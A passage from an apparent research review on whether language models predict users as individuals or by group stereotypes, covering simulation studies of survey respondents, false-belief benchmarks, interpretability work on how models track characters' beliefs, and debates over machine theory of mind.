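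A normalized score can also make weak predictions look strong. On the same 150 questions, Opus 5.5 scored 0.77 given only the five demographic facts. The score can also exceed 1.0. Suppose someone gives one answer to a question 80% of the time and another 20% of the time. Their answers on two occasions will match $0.8^2 + 0.2^2 = 68\%$ of the time, but a model that always predicts their usual answer will be right 80% of the time, for a normalized accuracy of 1.18.

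Opus 5.5 was more accurate than GPT-4o under every condition, but it benefited about as much from personal evidence. Compared with demographic facts, the interview and survey answers together raised accuracy by 12.1 points for GPT-4o and 12.4 for Opus 5.5. Better models seem to guess better about everyone without getting much more out of what a particular person has revealed.

Three of the researchers cofounded Simile, a company that develops simulations of human behaviour, and a fourth owns shares in it. They collected the data before the company existed but revised the paper afterwards.

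### Closer to the person than to nobody in particular

For 200 participants, Park and colleagues also checked whether each person's simulation agreed more with that person or with a generic simulation that had no information about them.

| Simulation based on | Agreement with the generic simulation | Agreement with the person |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic facts | 75% | 61% |
| Interview and survey answers | 64% | 73% |

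We would expect the first row from any sensible predictor, because demographic facts give it little reason to depart from its default. The second row is better evidence of individualized modeling, because the extra information moved the answers away from the default and toward those of the right person. When asked again two weeks later, these participants repeated their own answers 80% of the time.

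A second test measured whether each simulation agreed more often with the person or with the demographic simulation. Simulations based on a short self-description agreed with the demographic simulation 15.6 points more often than with the person. Not all of that difference is stereotyping, since both simulations came from the same model and would share its response tendencies. Simulations based on the interview and survey answers agreed with the person 3.6 points more often than with the demographic simulation, despite those shared tendencies.

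Personal evidence also reduced some of the differences in accuracy between groups. The gap in GSS accuracy between the best- and worst-predicted education levels fell from 6.9 points with demographic facts to 2.7 with the interview and survey answers, no larger than the gap in people's own consistency. For political ideology, the gap fell from 7.9 points to 5.2. Interviews alone did not reliably narrow the gap for ideology, and they widened the gap for race from 1.8 points to 3.6.

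### Retrieving an answer and inferring it

Even without the 27 overlapping questions, a model could score well by finding answers that people happened to give while talking about something else. Park and colleagues distinguish this *retrieval* from *inference*, in which the model works out an answer that the person never gave. For example, a participant who says he has been on disability for 17 years probably doesn't have a supervisor at work.

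Opus 5.5 read 200 interview transcripts and marked whether each of the person's General Social Survey (GSS) answers was stated, implied or neither. On average, 10.5% of a person's answers were stated in the transcript and another 31% were implied. The transcripts covered facts and behaviour much better than opinions.

| Type of question | Stated | Stated or implied |
|---|---|---|
| Facts and behaviour | 32% | 70% |
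| Self-descriptions | 16% | 72% |
| Political attitudes and votes | 2% | 26% |
| Social and moral attitudes | 1% | 24% |

Retrieval and inference explain only part of the improvement. On answers that the transcript neither stated nor clearly implied, the model still did 5 points better with the interview than with demographic facts. These make up about 59% of all answers, so they contribute roughly 3 of the 9 points gained. The researchers conclude that some further process is involved, but the model may instead be picking up hints too weak for it to mark as implying an answer.

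Retrieval shows that a model can find and use what a person said, which matters for a chatbot but is little evidence of how it models people. Inference is more interesting, though it isn't always about the individual. In one case, the inference about a participant's view of the death penalty was based on their remark that they were very liberal or progressive in almost all situations, which is stereotype lookup with a group taken from the interview. A participant who distrusts banks because of their recent behavior, and prefers credit unions, gives the model a personal reason to draw on.

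An earlier test with GPT-4o supports the same conclusion. For 59 participants, the researchers removed the 30 questions that were easiest to answer by retrieval, which left the interview with a lead of 0.095 in normalized accuracy over demographic facts. Removing another 30 that were easiest to answer by inference reduced the lead to 0.080. Retrieval and inference both contributed to the lead, but most of it remained after both removals.

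Two further experiments changed the transcripts. In one, the researchers had a language model reduce each transcript to a bulleted summary, which kept the content but removed the participant's way of speaking. GSS accuracy was 68.7%, compared with 69.4% for the full transcript, so the model wasn't relying much on dialect, vocabulary or other group cues in the wording. In the other, they removed a random 80% of each transcript, and accuracy fell only to 67.1%. A fifth of the interview thus provided about three quarters of its advantage over demographic facts. The combined estimate predicts such diminishing returns, but repetition within interviews could also produce them.

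### Economic games and other failures

Personal evidence didn't improve predictions in the economic games, such as the dictator game, in which a participant receives $5 and decides how much to give to a stranger. Across the five games, no simulation predicted people's choices better than the sample average did, within the margin of error. In a separate comparison, each participant's predicted choices correlated with the actual ones at 0.56 when the model had demographic facts and at 0.45 when it had the interview and survey answers.

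No transcript stated how the person would play, and Opus 5.5 found a basis for inferring it in only 5.5% of cases. In the weighting formula, the interview was a very noisy measure of how someone would play, so a good estimator would have given it almost no weight. The drop in correlation suggests that the model gave it some weight anyway. Park and colleagues attribute the failure mainly to *hyper-rationality*, the tendency of simulated people to choose the highest-paying option more readily than real people do.

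The simulations also still differ from real people as a population. The table shows four of the eight distortions that the researchers measured.

| | Demographic facts | Interview and survey answers | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread of answers relative to people's | 0.70 | 0.87 | 1 |
| Average correlation between two GSS answers | 0.36 | 0.21 | 0.12 |
| Average correlation between attitudes and political ideology | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.26 |
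| Size of experimental effects relative to people's | 8.2 | 4.9 | 1 |

Across all eight measures, personal evidence closed a median of 53.5% of the gap between the demographic simulations and people. Hyper-rationality was the only distortion it didn't reduce. Even a sound predictor would show some of the other distortions, because it leaves out the unpredictable part of people's answers, which adds spread and weakens correlations. The last row is affected too, because standardized effects look larger when answers vary too little.

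Training helped more than prompting alone. Training Qwen3.5-27B, a smaller open-weight model, on participants' interviews and survey answers closed a median of 69% of the gap, compared with 28% for training on demographic facts. In the games, the trained models still gave nearly everyone the same answer, whichever data they were trained on.

### Five hundred past answers

*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) reports a less favourable result. A *digital twin* here is a language model that is given one person's data and answers as that person. The researchers used the Twin-2K-500 dataset, which contains each participant's answers to more than 500 questions about demographics, personality, cognitive ability and economic preferences. They then recruited 1,784 of the same people across 19 new studies, on topics such as hiring algorithms, sharing misinformation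 and luxury goods, and compared their answers with the twins' on 164 outcomes.

Accuracy in the table is one minus the average error as a fraction of the scale's length. On a scale from 1 to 7, an answer of 6 when the person said 5 therefore scores 0.83. The correlation is across people for each outcome, so it measures whether the twins' answers rank people correctly.

| Information given to GPT-4.1 | Accuracy | Correlation with people |
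|---|---|---|
| More than 500 past answers, including demographics | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| None | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| No model, random answers | 0.629 | 0.001 |

The past answers did not significantly improve accuracy over demographic facts, but they did improve the correlation. Correlation can improve even when accuracy does not. Suppose two people with the same profile rate their lack of control over their lives at 2 and 4. A model with only the profile might predict 3 for both, while a model with their past answers might predict 3 and 5. Both models are off by one point on average, but only the model with past answers gets the order right. One real outcome on lack of control showed a similar pattern, with the correlation rising from 0.105 to 0.555 and accuracy only from 0.892 to 0.907.

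Peng and colleagues conclude that the twins rely on demographic stereotypes. Their main evidence is that a twin's answers were on average 0.132 away from those of a demographic twin of the same person, on a scale from 0 to 1, but 0.252 away from the person's own. However, a perfectly sound predictor could easily show this pattern. Let $y$ be a person's answer, scaled to have a variance of 1, $d$ the expected answer given demographics, and $f$ the expected answer given everything in the dataset. If $r_d$ and $r_f$ are the correlations of these predictions with the person's answer, then

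$$E[(f-d)^2] = r_f^2 - r_d^2 \qquad\text{and}\qquad E[(y-f)^2] = 1 - r_f^2.$$

The full prediction can be closer to the person than to the demographic prediction only if $r_f^2$ is above one half, which requires a correlation above 0.71. A sound predictor with a correlation of 0.5, more than twice the twins' correlation, would still fail the test. The researchers measured absolute rather than squared distances, but the same problem arises. Passing such a test is informative, as when the interview-based simulations passed a similar one, but failing it shows only that the answers were hard to predict.

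Another analysis in the paper suggests that the twins did use personal evidence, and that much of their shortfall came from the evidence itself. The researchers trained XGBoost, a standard statistical learning method, separately on each outcome, using the participants' full data and other people's actual answers. Even with 650 people to learn from, its correlation was below 0.29. The twins matched the correlation XGBoost reached with about 180 people, although they had seen nobody's answers to the new questions.

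A likely explanation for the gap between this study and the interview study is how closely the evidence matched the questions. Interviews about people's lives and politics cover the same subjects as the survey, whereas personality scores are only loosely related to someone's view of hiring algorithms. Park and colleagues warn that an interview about fashion would do little to predict exercise. Neither the choice of model nor the amount of text explains the gap. Peng and colleagues tried several other models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, but the best correlation, 0.232, came from GPT-4.1 with its randomness turned down.

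The two papers also report different kinds of correlation. Park and colleagues correlate each person's predicted and actual scores across traits or games. A model can do well on that measure, as on Zhong and colleagues' alignment scores, by predicting what is typical of most people. With only demographic facts, Opus 5.5 reached a correlation of 0.73 for personality, though its average error was no better than predicting the sample average for everyone. Correlating across people, which gave the 0.197 figure, is a stricter test of whether a model can tell individuals apart.

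### What one person sees in an inkblot

Past answers should be least useful when people's responses are idiosyncratic. In *Free-form Association Tasks Reveal Stereotype Hallucination in Large Language Models*, Zhao, Guilbeault and Goldberg (2026) showed 300 people four images each from a set of four Rorschach inkblots and eight abstract artworks. For each image, participants named three objects, three concepts and one feeling that came to mind. In a *leave-one-out* test, the researchers gave GPT-4o mini a participant's responses to three of the images and asked it to respond to the fourth as that participant.

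The model's responses were more varied than when it knew only a person's group, but considerably less varied than people's. Its responses for two different people were also more alike than the two people's own responses. They were almost as similar for people from different groups as for people from the same group, so the model was giving everyone roughly the same generic response rather than stereotyping them by group.

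The results differed when the researchers asked the model how whole groups would respond. They had two language models guess, from the words alone, which of two groups a response was meant to represent, such as Republicans or Democrats. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Responses | Correct guesses |
|---|---|
| People's own | 46 to 60% |
| People's predictions of how each group would respond | 57 to 79% |
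| GPT-4o mini's predictions of how each group would respond | 71 to 99.9% |

People in different groups saw much the same things, but the model predicted sharp differences between them. The instructions encouraged the exaggeration by claiming that research had found significant differences between the groups, but people who read the same claim exaggerated much less. GPT-4o mini could evidently draw on stereotypes, but it didn't show them when the prompt contained a person's past responses and didn't mention a group.

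The leave-one-out result comes from one small, older model, which is too little evidence for the limit in the architecture of language models that Zhao and colleagues infer from it. They also measured mainly how varied the responses were, and even a sound predictor would give similar responses for everyone if it could learn little from three images. To show that the model missed something about the individual, researchers would need to know how much a person's responses to three inkblots reveal about the fourth. They could, for example, ask other people to make the same prediction.

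### From a simulated person to a user

The interview results are good evidence that a model can use what a particular person has said to predict their other views. But Opus 5.5 was prompted solely to simulate a specific real respondent and answer exactly as that person would. A chatbot's user usually wants help with something else and doesn't ask the model to work out their views on topics like the death penalty.

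The model might not form such an estimate unless someone asks for it, or might form one and not use it, as Dey and colleagues' models often did with changed preferences. Users also reveal less than the interviewees, whose shortened transcripts still contained about 1,300 words about their own lives, in answer to questions that sociologists had designed to draw them out.

The same data could support a more direct test. The model would receive a participant's interview answers as earlier messages from its user, with no instruction to simulate anyone. The user would then ask for advice that should depend on an attitude they reported in the survey but never stated in the interview, such as where to keep their savings if they distrust banks. As a control, the researchers would swap in the interview of another participant with the same demographic profile but the opposite attitude. If the advice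 fitted the actual user better than the substitute, the model would be using individual evidence unprompted. If it fitted both equally well, the researchers could ask the model how the user would answer the survey question, to check whether it can still predict the attitude when asked.

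## Whether models track what a speaker knows and falsely believes

What a person has heard, missed or misunderstood in a conversation doesn't follow from their age, job or politics. An experimenter can vary only whether someone was in the room when a plan changed, and that person's belief about the plan will differ. Stereotype lookup predicts that the model's estimate of the belief will be the same in both cases. A model that combines group and personal evidence should almost ignore the group here, because hearing a sentence is very strong evidence of knowing what it said.

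The test is stricter when the person holds a false belief, because if the belief is true, a model can appear to know what the person thinks just by reporting the facts. Some false beliefs are typical of a group, such as young children's belief in Santa Claus, and a model could guess these from the group alone. The best tests therefore use invented facts that no generalization covers.

### A missed update, turn by turn

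In an example adapted from Ghosh, Koupaee and colleagues' *DIAMONDS* (2025), Alex, Chen and Maya are planning a science fair. Handouts cost $2 each and motors $20 each. The table tracks the total cost and what each person believes it to be.

| Turn | What happens | Actual cost | Alex and Maya believe | Chen believes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Alex needs 15 handouts and Chen needs 6 motors | $150 | $150 | $150 |
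| 2 | Chen leaves the room | $150 | $150 | $150 |
| 3 | Alex now needs 20 handouts | $160 | $160 | $150 |
| 4 | Chen returns, and nobody mentions the handouts | $160 | $160 | $150 |
| 5 | Chen now needs 8 motors | $200 | $200 | $190 |

Chen ends up believing that the fair will cost $190. That was never the actual cost, so a model can't find the answer by going back to an earlier point in the conversation. It has to work out the total from what Chen heard. If $u_i$ is what someone says at turn $i$ and $W_i$ is the set of people who hear it, person $p$'s belief after $t$ turns is

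$$B_p(t) = f(\{u_i : i \le t,\; p \in W_i\}),$$

assuming that people believe what they hear and forget nothing. The actual cost is the same function $f$ applied to every turn. The person's group doesn't appear in the formula at all.

### False beliefs in the first person

The task is much easier when people state their beliefs outright. *Belief in the Machine* (Suzgun, Gur and colleagues, 2024) introduced KaBLE, a benchmark that puts 1,000 statements, half true and half false, into 13 kinds of question. In one kind, the user says "I believe that cracking your knuckles will give you arthritis" and asks "Do I believe that cracking your knuckles will give you arthritis?" The model can answer yes, no or undeterminable. The correct answer is always yes, because the question is about what the user believes, whether or not the claim is true. Other versions ask the same about James or Mary.

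Models confirmed that the user held a stated belief 92.1% of the time when the belief was true, but only 54.4% of the time when it was false. When the false belief belonged to another person, James or Mary, they confirmed that the person held it 80.7% of the time.

The journal version appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in November 2025 and covers 24 models. The table shows how much accuracy drops from true to false beliefs, as reported in Nature Asia's *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025).

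| Models | The user's beliefs | Someone else's beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| Released before GPT-4o (May 2024) | 38.6% | 15.5% |
| GPT-4o and later | 34.3% | 1.6% |

The newer models had almost closed the gap for Mary but not for the user. They could evidently separate a false belief from the facts, but often failed to when the belief was the user's.

Suzgun and colleagues noticed that models tended to correct the user instead of acknowledging the belief. They also suggest that models struggle with statements that conflict with their training data. That can't explain the difference between the two columns, since Mary's false beliefs conflict with the training data just as much as the user's.

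Nguyen and Salim (2026), in *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It*, examined the tendency to correct users by giving ten open-weight models KaBLE's first-person question with 18 different ways of expressing a belief. With "I believe", the models confirmed true beliefs 28 percentage points more often than false ones. The gap grew to 50 points with "I vaguely remember", but with "I seriously doubt" the models confirmed false beliefs 14 points more often than true ones.

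The reversal is informative because someone who doubts a false claim is right. The models were more likely to say yes when the user's attitude matched the facts, whether the user believed or doubted the claim. They often seem to have answered whether the user was right instead of what the user thought. Nguyen and Salim call this *task confusion*.

In a sample of the models' written reasoning, 43% of the answers mainly checked the claim. When the claim was false, these answers were correct 25% of the time, compared with 76% for the rest. To test whether checking caused the errors, the researchers added an instruction that required, permitted or forbade it. The table shows accuracy on false claims.

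| The user's words | No instruction | Checking required | Checking permitted | Checking forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I believe", "think", "suppose" or "am certain" | 48% | 37% | 57% | 81% |
| "I am 80% confident" | 57% | 36% | 59% | 82% |
| "I vaguely remember" | 33% | 25% | 39% | 62% |

Telling one recent model, Qwen 3.5 35B-A3B, not to fact-check raised its accuracy on false "I believe" statements from 33% to 96%. This is good evidence that the model could do the task once the task was clear.

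This evidence is less conclusive than it looks because the correct answer is always "yes", so anything that makes a model more agreeable also raises its score. Nguyen and Salim still found the effect when they moved "yes" to different positions among the options, but this rules out only a preference for a position, not for the word. Questions such as "I believe X. Do I not believe X?" would be a better control, which Nguyen and Salim leave to later work.

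Llama 3.1 8B did show a more specific effect. Weakening the attention from the model's answer to the claim raised its accuracy at confirming false beliefs from 59% to 71%. Its accuracy at judging whether false claims were true fell only from 83% to 80%, so it hadn't just started saying yes to everything. The same change had little benefit in the other nine models.

Even a perfect score on this question would be little evidence of how a model represents its user, because the question repeats the statement and a model can match the two. Failures are also ambiguous, because people rarely ask a chatbot what they believe, so a model might reasonably treat the question as a request to check the claim. A model that corrects the user must have registered the claim, and may well have registered that the user believes it. The errors are therefore better evidence of how chatbots respond to a user's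 false belief than of whether they encode it. They still matter for a user who wants an accurate record of their own views, for example in note-taking.

### Participants who miss part of the conversation

DIAMONDs contains 3,786 questions about conversations like the one about the science fair. Ghosh and colleagues had language models write the conversations from scripts that set who left, who returned and which quantities changed. Some questions are about the actual total, and others are about the total from one participant's point of view.

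The models tested, which included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are now about two years old. Their accuracy averaged 80.0% on questions about the actual totals and 55.1% on questions about a participant's point of view. When the participant had a false belief, accuracy fell to 27.0%.

The 80% suggests that neither the arithmetic nor the length of the conversations was the main obstacle. But an accuracy score counts different kinds of error the same. In the science fair example, an answer of $200 would mean the model had credited Chen with everything the others knew, while an answer of $150 would mean it had stopped updating his belief when he left the room. Only the first error amounts to ignoring what Chen missed.

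People also change their minds, and a model may need to remember what they used to think. Nguyen, Phan and Gonzalez (2026), in *Dynamic Theory of Mind as a Temporal Memory Problem*, tested this with a set of questions called DToM-Track. In their example, a customer assumes that a restaurant takes same-day bookings, then learns at turn 4 that it requires 24 hours' notice. The questions ask what the customer believed before and after the update, and when the belief changed. Two copies of Llama 3 70B wrote the conversations. Before every line, each copy wrote its character's thoughts, which were hidden from the other copy, and each changed its character's belief at a planned turn.

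Six models, including Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-4o mini, scored between 36% and 63% overall, where guessing would score 25%. Both large and small models were good at identifying the current belief but much worse at recalling the earlier one. They did best on questions about when the belief had changed, possibly because the speakers signalled the change with phrases such as "Actually" or "I just realized".

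The researchers compare the pattern to human memory, in which recent information interferes with older information. But in their restaurant example, the earlier belief is false and the later one is true, so a model that reported the restaurant's actual policy would show the same pattern. If such examples are common in the dataset, models reporting facts instead of the speaker's beliefs could explain part of the result. Testing models on conversations in which someone is talked out of a *true* belief would separate the two explanations.

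Results for newer models come from different tasks. In the classic test, someone moves an object while a character is out of the room, and the model has to say where the character will look for it. *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* reports that models had already reached the ceiling on this test by 2024. It also warns that models may succeed without tracking beliefs, since small changes to the story, such as making the containers transparent, could make them fail.

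*Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (2026) gave models the harder task of acting so that someone else would form a particular belief. Older models did worse when that belief was about another person's belief than when it was an ordinary one, but newer models did not. Every model still did better when the goal didn't involve anyone's beliefs.

Wording can also make a false belief easier to guess. *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* reports that language models, like people, attribute false beliefs more readily after "John thinks" than after an indirect cue such as "John looks in the...". Only 34% of the 41 open-weight models in the study were sensitive to what a character could know, though larger models were more sensitive. A test can avoid the effect of wording by keeping the question the same and varying what someone witnessed.

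### How a model separates a character's belief from the facts

Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024), in *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, looked for beliefs inside Mistral 7B. In one story, a barista called Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk and a coworker replaces it with almond milk. Noor sees the swap in one version but not in the other. The researchers paired each story with a statement, such as that the pitcher contains oat milk. They then trained linear probes on the model's attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, to detect whether the statement was true and whether the character believed it.

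Many heads encoded whether the statement was true, which the researchers treat as the model's own belief. Probes on most heads could not recover Noor's belief, but probes on a group of heads in the middle layers did so with over 80% accuracy.

They then steered the model along the direction for false statements that the character believes. Accuracy on questions about false beliefs rose from 33% to 66%, while accuracy on true beliefs fell from 95% to 85%. The share of stories for which the model answered both versions correctly rose from 31% to 58%, so it hadn't merely started to treat every character as mistaken. Steering along a random direction had almost no effect.

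These results show that a model can encode and use a character's belief, but not how it retrieves that belief when asked. *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) traces this process, mainly in Llama 3 70B. Suppose Bob fills a bottle with beer, then Carla fills a cup with coffee, and neither sees what the other does. Someone then asks the model what Carla believes the cup contains.

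1. *Ordering.* While reading, the model marks each character, container and drink as the first or second of its kind. Carla is the second character, the cup the second container and coffee the second drink.
2. *Binding.* At the word "coffee", the model stores the markers for Carla and the cup alongside the marker for the drink.
3. *Binding lookback.* The question mentions Carla and the cup, so the model brings copies of their markers to the end of the text. Attention matches these copies to the ones stored at "coffee" and retrieves the marker "second drink".
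4. *Answer lookback.* The model uses that marker to find the second drink and retrieves the word itself, "coffee".

If the story adds that Carla can see Bob, the model also performs a *visibility lookback*. It creates a marker for who can see whom and uses it to retrieve information about Bob, which it adds to what Carla knows.

The best evidence for the intermediate markers comes from an experiment with two stories. In the original story, the correct answer is coffee, the second drink. The other story reverses the order of the characters and containers and uses new drinks, and its correct answer is tea, the first drink. The researchers copied activations at the final token from the other story into the original. When the activations came from beyond layer 56, the model answered "tea". When they came from layers 34 to 52, it answered "beer", which is the first drink in the original story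 but not the correct answer to either story. The activations from those layers must have encoded something like "the first drink", which the model then looked up in the original story.

No stereotype about Carla could produce this result, because the markers depend only on the order in which things appear. But neither character in the basic stories has a false belief. Each knows what is in one container and doesn't know what is in the other, so the first four steps could equally be tracking who did what. Only the visibility lookback deals with what a character perceives. Prakash and colleagues also report that the mechanism generalizes to the dataset with Noor's story, which includes false beliefs.

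Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, studied a direct conflict between belief and fact. In their example, Anna believes that a cup is blue, but it is actually red. In several models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, they found two components that together determine the answer:

- A *value slot* holds a colour. Copying the slot's contents from another sentence changes the model's answer to the colour in that sentence. This works almost equally well whether the question is about Anna's belief or about the actual cup, so the slot doesn't determine whose colour it is.
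- A *router*, located at the question, selects which colour the model reports. One router selects Anna's belief and a separate one selects reality.

Removing the belief router from OLMo 2 7B reduced its accuracy on questions about Anna's belief from 96% to 0%. Removing the reality router reduced accuracy on questions about the actual cup from 100% to 2%. Removing random directions of the same size had almost no effect.

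Steele and colleagues also ran a comparison in which only what a person witnessed changes, so stereotype lookup can't explain a difference in the model's answers. Two characters each paint an object a different colour, and an observer sees only one of them do it. Changing which painter the observer saw changed the model's answer about the observer's belief in about 99% of cases.

On both accounts, the model stores information about the story as it reads and, when asked a question, works out whose point of view to use. It doesn't seem to keep a separate record for each character. If models treat users the same way, a probe applied before the relevant question might find no estimate of the user's belief, even if the model would answer correctly.

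### From story characters to the user

All three studies concern named characters in short stories. A user, by contrast, says "I", reveals beliefs over many messages and expects help, and training on human ratings may have taught the model to correct the user's mistakes. The KaBLE results suggest that these differences matter. The model could use the same mechanism for Mary and the user, but then override the result for the user out of a habit of fact-checking. It could also have a separate, less reliable mechanism for first-person beliefs.

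*Mechanist* (2026) addresses a closely related question. It distinguishes world knowledge, personal belief and attributed belief, and identifies attention heads involved in tracking beliefs in two families of open models, Pythia and OLMo. But the Pythia models only continue text, so they have no user in the sense that a chatbot does.

Researchers could test more directly whether a model uses the same mechanism to track the beliefs of users and characters. They could take the belief router they found with sentences about Anna and apply it in a chatbot when a user writes "I believe the cup is blue". If the router makes the model report the user's belief instead of the facts, the model probably uses the same mechanism for both. If it works only for Anna, evidence about characters doesn't apply to users.

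A behavioural test should avoid asking about beliefs. Suppose an assistant can read the user's calendar, which shows that a colleague has moved a meeting from two o'clock to one. The user asks for somewhere to have lunch before the meeting. If nothing suggests that the user has seen the change, the assistant should mention it. In a matched conversation where the user has already accepted the new time, it should just suggest somewhere quick. The two users could otherwise be identical, so only a model that tracks what each user knows would respond correctly to both.

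### Training on simulated mental states

Ordinary conversations don't record what the user was thinking, which is one obstacle to training models for such situations. In *Mind2Dialogue* (2026), Wang, Zhou and colleagues try to supply this information with simulated users.

1. A simulator gives an invented user a personality and a reason to seek help. It also keeps a record of the user's mental state, including unresolved goals, values, mood and current concerns, and updates it at every turn.
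2. The simulator writes the user's next message from that record.
3. An "Oracle" assistant, which can also see the record, writes the reply.
4. The researchers train another model, the student, to produce the Oracle's replies without seeing the record.

Training improved every personalization score for Qwen2.5 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 3 7B. Their scores for writing replies that followed a user's preferences rose by 27 to 41 percentage points. Qwen and Llama also improved on all three tasks that used false-belief stories, and Qwen gained 13 points at inferring a character's belief from what the character saw. OLMo improved on one of these tasks and got worse on the other two.

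The method has a limit that follows from what the student can see. If $x$ is the conversation, $s$ the hidden mental state and $a$ the reply, a student that learns perfectly will produce

$$P_{\text{student}}(a \mid x) = \sum_s P(s \mid x)\,P_{\text{oracle}}(a \mid x, s).$$

The student can learn to respond to the user's state when the conversation reveals it. Otherwise, it learns to respond to the states that usually accompany such conversations in the training data. These form a prior over simulated people, which may contain stereotypes because a language model writes the states from personality profiles. The flight task gives another reason for caution. Models there learned more from an assistant that reasoned from the traveller's choices than from one that already knew the answer, and the Oracle is more like the latter.

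The personalization tests concern users but mainly measure preferences, and the false-belief tests concern characters in stories. A student model could therefore improve on both and still fail to detect that its own user has missed an update.

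## What each reading implies for claims about theory of mind

Theory of mind is the capacity to attribute beliefs, knowledge and goals to others and to use those attributions to predict or respond to them. Language models encode attributes of their users, such as age and gender, but concluding from this that they have some theory of mind would skip several steps.

### From attributes to mental states

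Being 75, Korean or wealthy is not a mental state, and one can often predict what people will do without attributing mental states to them. *Introduction to Folk Psychology* (Andrews, Spaulding and Westra, 2020) gives Maibom's example of a restaurant customer who can predict the waiter's behaviour from what waiters normally do. The waiter's beliefs therefore hardly matter unless he does something odd, such as sitting down and eating the customer's food. Similarly, a chatbot that gives older users simpler instructions may have learned only that instructions for older readers tend to be simple.

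Character traits, such as honesty or insecurity, are closer to mental states. Westra's *Stereotypes, Theory of Mind, and the Action-Prediction Hierarchy* distinguishes them from beliefs by how long people expect them to last. Someone who thinks New York City is the capital of New York State will change their mind on hearing that it is Albany, but people don't expect a dishonest person to become honest that quickly. If a model has encoded a user's belief, its estimate of that belief should therefore change when the user learns they were wrong.

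Even an estimate of a user's mental state may describe only the user's group. Suppose a model assumes that a 75-year-old user doesn't know what a passkey is. That is an estimate of a mental state, but if the model assumes the same of every 75-year-old, the estimate isn't based on evidence about this user. To base it on such evidence, the model would have to drop the assumption when the user mentions setting up a passkey last week, and adopt it for a 25-year-old who asks where to type one in. The model also has to use the estimate, for example by explaining passkeys only to the user who needs it.

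If a model only looks up stereotypes, it can at most assign users the mental states typical of their group. Evidence that it models users as individuals is also evidence that it has part of theory of mind. If a model combines group and personal evidence, a single test early in a conversation could easily underestimate its ability.

### Predicting a partner and adapting to one

A model may predict someone correctly and then ignore its own prediction. Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, call the ability to predict others *literal theory of mind* and the ability to adapt to them *functional theory of mind*. They measure adaptation by regret, the reward a model misses by not giving the best response to its particular partner. Over $T$ rounds,

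$$\text{regret} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} (r_t^{*} - r_t),$$

where $r_t$ is the model's reward in round $t$ and $r_t^{*}$ is the reward from the best response.

In the simplest experiment, models played 100 rounds of Rock, Paper, Scissors against an opponent that made the same move every time. A win was worth 1, a tie 0 and a loss −1. The researchers also had each model predict the opponent's next move, and calculated what its regret would have been if it had always acted on its predictions.

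| Player | Correct predictions | Regret per round | Regret per round if it had acted on its predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple learning program | 97% | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| Llama 2 70B | 97% | 0.97 | 0.05 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 97% | 0.54 | 0.05 |
| DeepSeek-R1 Distilled 32B | 64% | 0.07 | 0.54 |

Llama 2 predicted the opponent almost perfectly but played the three moves about equally often, which gives a regret of about 1. Playing this way makes sense against an unknown opponent who might exploit any pattern, but not against one who has played Rock fifty times in a row.

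The models still did poorly when given the prediction. Mixtral's regret was 0.64 when the prompt included its own prediction. Even when Llama 3 70B was told what the opponent was about to do, its regret was 0.24, three times that of the learning program, which had only experience to learn from. The models had particular trouble reasoning over the long record of earlier rounds.

The DeepSeek model, which its developers had trained to reason at length, showed the opposite pattern, playing very well but predicting poorly. In two of the three games the researchers tried, however, it did much worse than the learning program against opponents that responded to its moves. A model can therefore be good at either prediction or adaptation without being good at the other, so researchers need to test both. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, calls the difference a knowing-doing gap, and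 *DialToM* (2026) applies the distinction in a benchmark with separate tasks for inferring a speaker's mental state and forecasting where it will lead the conversation.

In the moved-meeting example, a chatbot with this gap would say, if asked, that its user still expects the old time, but it would recommend a restaurant as if the user knew the new time.

A system can achieve low regret, though, without having theory of mind in the sense used here. The opponent that always plays Rock has no beliefs, and the program that beat most of the language models only keeps track of moves and rewards. Riemer and colleagues accept this because they define theory of mind by what a system can do, without requiring it to represent anyone's mental state. Testing for that representation requires a task in which the right response depends on what the partner believes.

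### The dispute between Kosinski and Ullman

In early 2023 Michal Kosinski reported that GPT-3.5 solved classic false-belief tasks about as well as nine-year-old children. He considered two explanations and chose the first, that the tasks are valid tests and the model has theory of mind. The other was that the model doesn't have it and psychologists need to rethink the tests.

Ullman (2023), in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, replied by changing the tasks slightly. In one original task, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate". She can't see inside, so she should expect chocolate, and GPT-3.5 answered correctly. When Ullman made the bag transparent, the model still gave a 95% probability that she believed it contained chocolate. That probability was 98% when Sam couldn't read, and 87% when she had filled the bag and written the label herself.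 With the transparent bag, GPT-3.5 correctly said that Sam loves eating popcorn, but even an accidental double space in the prompt changed this answer to chocolate.

Ullman argued that failures on variations of theory-of-mind tests should count for more than a high average score, just as a machine that knows its times tables but can't multiply 213 by 261 has not learned to multiply. He also argued that even if a later model passed every variation, one could trust the tests for children and still doubt the model, because people judge minds partly by the process behind the behaviour. For example, people don't think a recorded "have a nice day" is friendly.

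Later tests weakened the case on both sides. Kosinski's published version, *Evaluating large language models in theory of mind tasks* (2024), used 40 tasks, each with a false-belief story, three closely matched stories in which the belief was true, and reversed versions of all four. A model solved a task only if it got all eight stories right, so it couldn't succeed by treating every character as mistaken. ChatGPT-4 solved 75% of the tasks, about as many as six-year-olds. If its errors were independent, it got about 96% of individual stories right.

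Some of the failures that Ullman found may also have little to do with beliefs. Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen (2024), in *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, found that models often failed to infer that someone who sees a transparent container recognizes what is in it. The survey *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes later work in which spelling out such implications removed many of the errors. A missed inference of this kind is a good explanation for the failure with the transparent bag, but less obviously for the failure with the label Sam wrote herself.

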